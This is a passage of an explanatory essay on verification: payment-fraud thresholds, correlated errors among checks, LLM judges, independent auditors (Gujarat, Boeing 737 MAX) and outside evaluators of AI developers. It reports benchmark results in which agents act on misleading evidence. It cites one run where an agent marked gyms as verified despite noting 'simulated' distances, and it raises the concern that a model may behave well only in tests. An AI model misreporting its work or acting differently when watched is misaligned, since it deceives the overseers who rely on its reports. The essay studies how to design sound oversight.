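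Banks could do something similar for account ownership. Whenever a bank attests that a new account belongs to a supplier, it could notify the supplier at the contact details already on file, rather than use a public log, which would reveal who pays whom. But a false certificate can be revoked before most people encounter it, whereas a payment may be gone within minutes, so the payer would have to wait until the supplier had received the notice and had time to object.

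### When an agent accepts a wrong record

An agent may act on an outdated or false record even when an accurate one exists. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents EnvTrustBench, a benchmark that measures how often this happens. Each case gives an agent an ordinary task, a plausible but misleading observation, and at least one way to discover the truth. In one case on the project's page, *Evaluating LLM Agents' Evidence-Grounding Robustness at Scale* (EnvTrustBench, 2026), the agent must decide whether a database migration may go ahead. It finds a claim that the compatibility checks have passed, but the authoritative records do not yet permit the migration. The agent fails if it relies on the claim and decides to proceed.

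Sheng and colleagues built 55 cases from 11 kinds of task and ran each case five times with each of 14 combinations of model and harness. Agents followed the misleading evidence to the wrong result in 3,206 of 3,850 runs (83.3%). The rate ranged from 55.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code to 96.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the OpenClaw harness.

The best combination's results also varied widely by task. It never failed on the database migration, and in the run that Sheng and colleagues examined in detail, this was because it checked the current records of authority before writing its decision. But it failed in all 25 runs when it had to choose which billing records to use. A company that tested this agent only on database work could not have told from the results whether to let it pay invoices.

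Sheng and colleagues designed the cases as a stress test and used each round's results to guide the next. The rates therefore do not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, where most records are accurate. The models date from spring 2026, and newer ones may check more often.

However, failures on ordinary tasks suggest a similar weakness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs and found that in 68 of them (72%), evidence contradicting the agent's mistake had appeared before the failure became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of the 68. In one run, an agent whose job was to verify results noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

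Sheng and colleagues also inspected the code of four open-source harnesses. All four could block a command until somebody approved it, but none could force the agent to confirm a claim or trace its source before relying on it. A gate that fetches the account owner's name directly from the bank does not depend on the agent to confirm the name or trace its source.

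## How much evidence is enough, and what does a second source add?

Even if the gate gets the account owner's name directly from the bank, the thief may have opened the account with forged papers. The company could also have a clerk phone the supplier, or a second clerk repeat the first one's work. Every check takes time and none eliminates the risk, so the company needs to know when it has enough evidence to pay.

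### The threshold for paying

Suppose the company can either pay now or hold the payment until an investigation reveals the truth. Holding costs C, and paying a thief loses L. If p is the probability that the account belongs to a thief, paying now loses p × L on average, while holding costs C either way. The company should therefore pay now only if:

p < C/L

In an invented example, L is $240,000, an investigation costs $50, and 1% of payments like this one are fraudulent. Each check misses 10% of frauds and always passes honest payments. The threshold is $50 ÷ $240,000, or about 0.021%, so the company should skip the investigation only if the chance of fraud is below about 1 in 4,800.

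Out of 100,000 such payments, 1,000 are fraudulent. One check passes 100 of these and all 99,000 honest payments, so a payment that passes has a 0.10% chance of being fraudulent, nearly five times the threshold. If a second check's errors are independent of the first's, it passes only 10 of the remaining 100 frauds. The chance of fraud falls to 0.010%, which is below the threshold, so the company can pay.

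But the second check may tend to miss the same frauds as the first. If each check misses a share q of frauds, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

q² + ρq(1 − q)

A correlation of 0 means the misses are independent, and a correlation of 1 means both checks always miss the same frauds. If each check misses 10% of frauds (q = 0.1) and the correlation is 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), both checks miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5% of frauds. A fraud that has passed the first check then has a 55% chance of passing the second, compared with 10% if the misses were independent.

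| Checks the payment has passed | Frauds that pass | Chance of fraud | Average loss from paying now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | $2,400 | Hold |
| One | 10% | 0.10% | $242 | Hold |
| Two, independent misses | 1% | 0.010% | $24 | Pay |
| Two, correlation of 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.056% | $133 | Hold |

The independent second check is worth up to about $26 per payment, because it replaces a $50 investigation with an average loss of $24. The correlated check catches some frauds that the first one missed, but it is worth almost nothing because the company would hold the payment and investigate with or without it. With these figures, a correlation above about 0.12 changes the decision from paying to holding.

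### Two checks that use the same file

When two checks miss the same error, a common cause is that both rely on the same file. Suppose software compares the account number on an invoice with the one in the company's supplier file, and a clerk phones the supplier on the number in that file. If a thief has replaced both numbers in the file with their own, the software finds a match on the thief's invoice and the clerk phones the thief.

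Suppose the thief manages this in 5% of frauds, the two checks err independently in the other 95%, and each check misses 10% of frauds overall. Then about 5.3% of frauds get past both checks, and the correlation between their misses is about 0.47.

Adding more checks that rely on the file hardly helps. In 5% of frauds the thief has altered the file, and those frauds would pass even a hundred such checks, so the chance of fraud could not fall below about 0.05%, more than twice the threshold. If the clerk instead took the supplier's phone number from the original signed contract, altering the file would not affect her check, and the company might be able to pay after two checks.

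### Requiring agreement or taking a vote

The calculation assumed that honest payments always pass. Suppose instead that each check independently blocks 5% of them. Among 10,000 payments, adding a second check would catch 9 more frauds and block about 470 more honest payments. Preventing those frauds saves $2.16 million. If each wrongly blocked payment costs $50 to sort out, the second check is clearly worthwhile. If each one costs $5,000 because suppliers stop delivering, the blocked payments cost about $2.35 million, which is more than the second check saves.

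A company can reduce false refusals by requiring only a majority of checks to pass, as He and Yu did with two of three validators. But this lets more frauds through. If three independent checks each miss 10% of frauds, 2.8% of frauds pass at least two, and the chance of fraud is 0.028%, which is above the threshold. Requiring two such checks to both pass protects the company better, because only 1% of frauds get through.

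*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that asking more language models to judge an answer can also increase the chance of accepting a wrong one when the judges share blind spots. If a forged invoice were so convincing that each judge had a 70% chance of accepting it, a majority vote would accept it 78% of the time with three judges and 90% of the time with nine.

### Programs written separately

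Software engineers have tried to make mistakes independent by having different people write separate versions of the same program. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether this works. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar reflections came from a threatening object. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began.

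The researchers then ran every program on a million random cases. Six never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed.

Some students had made the same mistake. The program had to detect when three points lay on a straight line, which happens when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and some appeared in programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several mistakes that others had made. Knight and Leveson suggest, as one explanation, that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who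 have never met make mistakes in the same places.

Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers can't calculate the reliability of separate versions by assuming that they fail independently, not that separate versions are useless. Supporters of the method still objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what the experiment had done.

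In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Programs from different agents and in different languages often contained the same error. Many programs checked whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size by using the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

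Combining the programs still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence for the method, but most of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program. That program accounted for 10,469 of the failures, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. The worst groups of three still failed 419 cases, apparently because at least two of the programs had the same fault.

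### Nurses who check each other's work

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The observers distinguished independent checks from primed ones, in which one nurse shares information that may influence the other, for example by asking "This is five millilitres, isn't it?"

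The hospital's rules required a second check for 3,563 doses. Only 36 of these (1.0%) received an independent check, while 3,296 (92.5%) received a primed one. For these 3,563 doses, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check than without one, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so double-checking may have had no benefit. Double-checks took 6.4 minutes on average.

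When a second check was optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower if nurses chose to do one. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have a reason to. But this was an observational study, and nurses who ask for a second check may also be more careful in other ways. Only 36 of the required checks were independent, too few to establish how well independent checking works. The study does show that a rule requiring two checks can result in almost no independent checking.

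The hospital's paperwork might not have shown this. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a research review, notes that a record of a completed check doesn't mean the check was independent. A payment gate that counts two signatures has the same weakness. It could instead have each clerk separately look up the account number and type it in without seeing the other's answer, and release the payment only if the numbers match.

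### Errors that language models share

A second language model costs much less than a second clerk, so a company might ask several models to check a payment. But the models' mistakes appear to overlap heavily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined results from HELM, a public collection of benchmark scores. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This rate was only about two percentage points higher for models from the same company, and it rose further when the models were more accurate.

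*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, by having each judge which of two responses was better in 400 pairs. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

The researchers summarise this loss of information as an effective number of judges, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 count as about 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, about one percentage point more often than the average judge. On 300 other pairs, about safety, the correlation was 0.60 and the vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average judge.

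Some of the correlation may come from the benchmarks. If the answer key is wrong, every accurate judge will appear to make the same mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors in estimating quantities, and lists errors in the key as one possible cause. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the correlation among ten weaker judges. The effect could be larger for judges that are rarely wrong, since a few bad labels would make up much of their apparent error.

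Other tests give similar results on different tasks:

- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, or 51 cases, when independence would predict fewer than one.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

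Nobody in these studies was checking payments, so a company shouldn't use the studies' correlations directly in its own calculation. But most of those correlations are far above the 0.12 that would change the decision in the invented example, and a company that assumed independence would probably pay too soon.

Using a different model for the second review may still help somewhat. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a test with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Song worked alone and could not fully verify the records of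 the same-model reviews.

Adding weaker models can make a group's errors more varied without making the group more accurate than its best members. When Hossain, Yousefi and Lim added five open-weight models to six frontier ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The vote's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok had reached by themselves.

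### Designing sources to fail differently

The United States designed its nuclear early warning system around a rule called dual phenomenology, which says that a warning of attack should be based on two physically different kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of rocket exhaust, and ground radars detect radio waves reflected from the missiles. Sunlight on high clouds can cause an infrared satellite to report a launch, as happened with a Soviet satellite in 1983, but it doesn't produce a radar echo. A second satellite of the same design might have made the same mistake.

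Different sensors don't help if their reports all pass through one faulty system. In November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live warning computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, and screens there showed a Soviet attack. Staff contacted the satellite and radar sites directly and learned that the sites had detected nothing.

In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to check an answer against a separate source. They changed one figure in the material that a small language model used to answer questions about company filings. Checking the answers against that same material caught 35% of the resulting errors, while checking them against the original passage caught 77%. With a second model, the rates were 68% and 90%. These rates are upper bounds because the researchers supplied the correct passage, which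 a working system would have to find.

Asking the model to answer repeatedly would not have exposed the problem, because agreement among its answers rose from 0.55 to 0.59 while accuracy fell from 50% to zero. In a separate live trial, the system described sample figures from AMD as Nvidia's, and the answer passed the system's check because the numbers matched its notes.

Changing how a source works can also reduce shared errors. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate written requirements into precise specifications. When two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time if the models wrote both in one language, and 21.9% of the time if they used two languages designed to differ. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. These reductions are useful but much too small to justify treating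 the two specifications as independent.

For the supplier payment, the bank's ownership record and a call to the old phone number work well together. Forged company papers can fool the bank, and a hijacked phone line can fool the clerk, but neither alone fools both. The checks are less independent against a thief who knows about both, since he can forge the papers and hijack the line. A company that tested its checks on clerical mistakes could therefore underestimate how often both would miss a planned fraud.

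### When good evidence lowers confidence

A second source can do worse than add nothing. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, analysed a model of an expert who must judge whether safety software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The expert can use two lines of evidence. In testing, engineers run the software and compare its responses with an oracle, which is whatever they use to decide whether a response is correct. In verification, they prove that the software meets its written specification. One set of starting beliefs gave these results:

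| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof only | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests with no failures | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Each line of evidence raises confidence by itself, but adding the proof to the tests increases the doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%. This happens because the expert believes beforehand that the software is very unlikely to be perfect, even if the specification is right. A proof would almost certainly fail on imperfect software, so with a right specification it has less than a 1% chance of succeeding. In the model, the proof always succeeds if the specification is wrong. A successful proof therefore raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% after the tests to 3.7%.

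The expert also believes that if the specification is wrong, the oracle is usually wrong too, and a wrong oracle would pass the software on every test, however badly it behaved. The proof therefore weakens the evidence from the tests.

Something similar could happen with the supplier payment. Suppose the supplier's office normally takes days to return a call, but this time somebody answers at once and reads out the new account number without looking it up. The clerk has her confirmation, but also a reason to suspect that the thief controls the line. If an earlier check relied on a text message to the same number, she should trust that check less too.

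Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some beliefs in their example may be unrealistic, and they don't claim that the effect is common. In another of their examples, each line of evidence alone left a doubt of 12%, and the two together left 4.5%. The second line helped, but multiplying the doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4%. The same caution about assuming independence applies to the four lines of evidence in Anthropic's Risk Report.

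### When nobody knows the probabilities

The threshold is easy to calculate, but the chance of fraud is often hard to estimate. In the invented example, 1% of payments were fraudulent and the company needed two independent checks. One check would be just enough if the true rate were 0.2%, and two would be too few if it were 5%. A company that has seen only three frauds among a few hundred changed accounts can't tell which of these rates is closest to the truth.

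The correlation between two checks is harder still to estimate, because joint misses are rare. Among 10,000 payments with 100 frauds, two independent checks would both miss about one fraud, and two checks with a correlation of 0.5 would both miss five or six. The company would have to lose several large payments to learn that its checks were not independent. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that no practical experiment can establish that separately written versions of a program fail independently at the extremely low failure rates needed when people's lives depend on it.

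A company can learn faster whether two checks miss the same frauds by planting fake ones, as it might to test a human reviewer. If it planted 200 and each check missed 10% of them, independent checks would both miss about 2, while checks with a correlation of 0.5 would both miss about 11. That difference is large enough to notice, and the company loses no money. But the test covers only the kinds of fraud the company thought to imitate.

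The company therefore can't avoid using judgement. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) reach a similar conclusion about safety claims in general, which people can rarely make with certainty. The company can use the formula to find out which guesses affect its decision. If the decision stays the same for every plausible fraud rate and correlation, the company doesn't need better estimates. If a small change in either would reverse the decision, the company should hold the payment or find a source that works differently.

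### Very large losses and harmful delays

For a catastrophic loss, the threshold depends on a guess about the worst case. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, and another month of testing would cost $1 million. The threshold is 0.01% if the worst plausible damage is $10 billion, and one in a million if it is $1 trillion. No test of the model could distinguish probabilities this small, and two reasonable people could easily disagree about the damage by a factor of 100.

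If the possible loss has no limit, the threshold is zero and the developer should never publish. But the same reasoning could forbid withholding the weights if someone can describe a remote way that withholding them leads to catastrophe. The formula also assumes that delaying an action reveals the truth, but a month of testing would reveal only part of what strangers might do with the weights. For such decisions, asking which single mistake would make all the evidence wrong may be more useful than multiplying uncertain probabilities.

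Holding an action can also do great and irreversible harm. In the earlier example, a patient needs a strong drug tonight and the hospital can't find the records. Suppose the patient has a 2% chance of dying if the doctor waits until morning, and the drug would be fatal only to someone with a particular allergy. The doctor should give the drug if the chance of the allergy is below 2%, a threshold almost a hundred times higher than the one for the supplier payment. A relative's answer to one question might be enough evidence, and if the gate required a second independent source, the patient could die waiting for it.

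## Who should choose, pay and check the verifiers?

A relative who answers a doctor's question about a patient's allergies usually wants the patient to live, but other sources have less reason to be careful. Suppose the buyer who ordered the manufacturer's goods earns a bonus for keeping suppliers happy and also chooses which clerk phones them about new bank details. A clerk who often reports that she couldn't confirm an account delays payments to suppliers, so he may start choosing a quicker one, and the checks can get worse without anyone lying.

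### What makes a verifier credible

Five things would make the clerk's word worth having:

- **Knowledge.** She knows how thieves redirect payments and what a suspicious call sounds like.
- **Access.** She can open the original contract and phone the supplier herself.
- **Independence.** Neither her pay nor her next assignment depends on the payment going out.
- **Something to lose.** She would face consequences if she confirmed a thief's account without making the call.
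- **A record that others can check.** The company can compare her past confirmations with what happened to the money.

Few verifiers of AI systems have all five. The people who understand a model best usually work for the company that built it. An outsider can be more independent, but she sees only what the company shows her. To see more, she may need a desk in its offices, a secrecy agreement and months of learning, and each of these ties her more closely to the company. Secrecy also makes it harder for her to build a public record. And if she fears losing her access more than anything else, she has a reason to keep quiet.

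In October 2026, Anthropic published its conditions for outside evaluators, which Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists as expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, independence means the evaluator owns no shares in the company and doesn't depend on it financially or operationally. The conditions don't require an evaluator to have something to lose if it is wrong. One that wrongly reassured the public would mainly damage its reputation, and perhaps not for years.

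### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay verifiers comes from pollution audits of factories. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to file a yearly report from an environmental auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement in a two-year experiment (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

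Under the old system, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed a false report could lose its certificate. Even with these safeguards, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

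The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
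4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors that they might. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously low.

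| Measure | Plant chose and paid | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in auditors' reports, compared with the colleges' (all pollutants) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new arrangement therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Better auditors were not the whole explanation, because audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once (9 in the first year and 15 in the second) reported more pollution at the plants they did not depend on for their fee.

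About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new arrangement than at the comparison plants. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The 0.21 figure also depended partly on a few very dirty comparison plants, and capping the most extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

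Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up in response to honest reports, probably because the regulator was much more likely to act against them. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when pollution was under one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the money mattered. They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300. They also warn that the results could weaken over time, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

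Under both arrangements, between a quarter and just over a third of the plants filed no report each year, and the worst polluters may have been among them. A gate that requires an auditor's attestation should therefore treat a missing audit as a failed one. Otherwise, the party with the most to hide can avoid scrutiny by not hiring an auditor.

### What may not carry over to AI

A pollution audit can be re-checked because a second chemist can measure the same pollutant at the same pipe. No instrument measures whether a model would deceive its developer when it mattered. A second evaluator could repeat the first one's tests, but both would reach the wrong conclusion if the model behaves well only in tests. Random re-checking works better for claims that can be checked against records, such as whether a person approved each change to a monitoring system.

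Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, but very few organisations can evaluate the most capable AI models. If there were only three evaluators, random assignment would soon send each back to the same developer. Frequent changes would also be expensive, because an evaluator needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields with this problem, such as financial auditing.

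An irreversible decision has to be re-checked before anyone acts on it. In Gujarat, finding a false report ten days later was soon enough to discipline the auditor and correct the regulator's information. If an evaluator wrongly clears a model and the developer publishes its weights, a re-check ten days later comes in time to punish the evaluator but too late to recall the weights.

An accounts department is much more like the Gujarat case than an AI developer is, because it makes many similar payments and someone can recheck each one. The manufacturer could randomly assign clerks to phone suppliers, instead of letting the buyer choose. Someone from another department could repeat one in five calls before the money is sent, and the clerks' pay could depend partly on whether the answers match.

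### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' own employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. These employees have excellent knowledge of the aircraft and access to it, but the manufacturer pays them. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave false readings.

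In its September 2020 final report on the design and certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than 10 seconds to respond when the aircraft's flight-control software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing employees who were authorised to act for the FAA knew of the test but did not tell the agency.

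The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who answered perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. It found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists in other safety disputes with Boeing, at the company's urging.

This history complicates the proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to use the FAA as a model for AI regulation. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wants qualified third parties to test frontier models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for the automated research that could speed these up. A government agency could then block a dangerous model, but it would still need someone to tell it what the developer's engineers know.

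Insiders can still supply useful evidence despite this failure. Boeing's staff found the slow response six years before the first crash, and a visiting inspector might never have thought to run that test. Employees of an AI developer can notice a problem during training, long before outsiders receive the finished model, and they can examine secrets that the company would never send to a contractor. An internal assessor may therefore be the best source on what happened in a training run, but a poor one on whether the company should continue it.

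Internal assessors become more credible if their findings can bypass the managers who want to proceed. OpenAI's written dissent is one way to do this. METR, the non-profit evaluator, proposed another in October 2026 when it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. At Boeing, a private interview might have given the engineers who knew about the 10 seconds a safer way to mention it.

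### METR's team at Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access much like an employee's (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

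Six METR employees have since received desks, company computers and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. According to Clubic, Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require the team to remove information only in narrow categories that both sides know beforehand, and METR may say publicly that a deletion was unjustified, without revealing what was deleted. This is a considerable concession, given an earlier Reuters report, cited by CNA, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

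Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's approval to publish. If SecureBio publishes a favourable review, readers can't tell whether Anthropic would have approved a damning one. They should therefore give the review less weight than a METR report, even if SecureBio's specialists know more about biology.

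METR's team still depends on Anthropic in one important way, because Anthropic chose it and made the commitment voluntarily. METR could lose access that few other evaluators have if it got into a bitter public dispute. Duflo and colleagues mention an argument from other research that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more hopeful, since the same auditors became more honest when their incentives changed. For METR's independence, sharing an office may therefore matter less than who can end the arrangement.

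The team may also be too small. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. This is his opinion, based on his experience of security audits, and he gives no measurements. Still, a small team has to choose what to examine, so readers need to know what it left out as well as what it found.

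Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also means fewer of METR's own experts can catch the team's mistakes.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A government chooses bank examiners and can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish. Bank supervision still shows that a company can pay for its own examination without controlling it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gets most of its money from fees that those banks must pay whether or not they like its findings.

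### Who appoints, who pays and who can act

| Arrangement | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays | What the verifier can see | What a bad finding can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | A random draw | A central fund | The plant, on three visits a year | The regulator can fine or close the plant |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR must not depend on Anthropic financially | Most of what Anthropic's risk teams see | METR can publish it |
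| White House accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | Whatever the developer agrees to | A committee of the developer's board oversees the remedy |
| EU: high-risk systems that need an outside check | Usually the provider | The provider | Documents, training data and, if necessary, the model | The verifier can refuse a certificate |
| EU: general-purpose models | The European Commission | Presumably the Commission | The model, through an interface or more directly | The Commission can order the provider to withdraw the model |

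The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed in September 2026, relies on the developers to arrange their own checks. Each company promises to run internal controls, have an internal team check them, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and give the team's and the outside reviewer's reports to an independent committee of its board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the wording. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

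A developer may choose its auditor, and nothing in the accord stops it from choosing a lenient one. The same arrangement failed in Gujarat even with recertification, a limit on repeat audits and the threat of closure, all of which the accord lacks. The signatories are better known than a textile plant, and their boards could face angry shareholders after an accident. But the risk to its reputation can keep an auditor honest only if outsiders can find out that its report was wrong.

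Under Articles 92 and 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do it, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Such orders work when people can use the model only through an interface, but not once its weights are published, and the Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before publication.

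Under Article 43, providers can assess their own high-risk systems for most of the uses the Act lists, such as screening job applicants. Some biometric systems need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out such checks. The provider can usually choose its notified body. The body must be independent of the provider, but it competes for the provider's business.

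California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. This would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to seek it from the least demanding organisation. If that organisation certified a developer by mistake, people injured by the developer's AI might lose the right to compensation. The attorney general could withdraw an organisation's approval, but would first have to discover that its standards were too low.

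California's AB 1405, also from 2025, would require auditors to register with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. Registration makes it possible to keep a record of complaints about each auditor, though few members of the public could recognise a bad audit. Illinois' SB 315, which The Decoder says Anthropic backed, provides for audits from 2028. That leaves time to train auditors, but models may change a great deal before the first report.

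*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes audits and embedded evaluators among five principles for a law on frontier AI. A law would fix one weakness of Anthropic's arrangement, because the company could no longer end it at will. The other weakness would remain if the law still let each company choose its own evaluator.

### What an audit of an AI developer could establish

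*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), contains the most detailed proposal. They want auditors to examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, the auditor mainly assesses a particular system and relies heavily on what the company says. They consider this the best that current practice achieves. At the highest, the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

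They recommend the first level for frontier developers in general and the second as the next goal for the leading ones. The second level involves deeper access and less reliance on the company's word. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. A first-level auditor's attestation therefore contains a good deal of the developer's testimony, and a gate shouldn't count the attestation and that testimony as separate sources. Stating the level on the audit report would at least show readers how much the auditor had to take on trust.

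Several of their proposals would reduce the auditor's dependence on the company:

- Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit.
- Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable auditor.
- Staff would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction.
- Auditors would set their own tests and criteria instead of only confirming the company's.
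- The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, auditors might find in March that agents have no route to the internet. If engineers open one in April, the finding should stop counting that day, as an expired attestation would in Salfeld-Nebgen's design.

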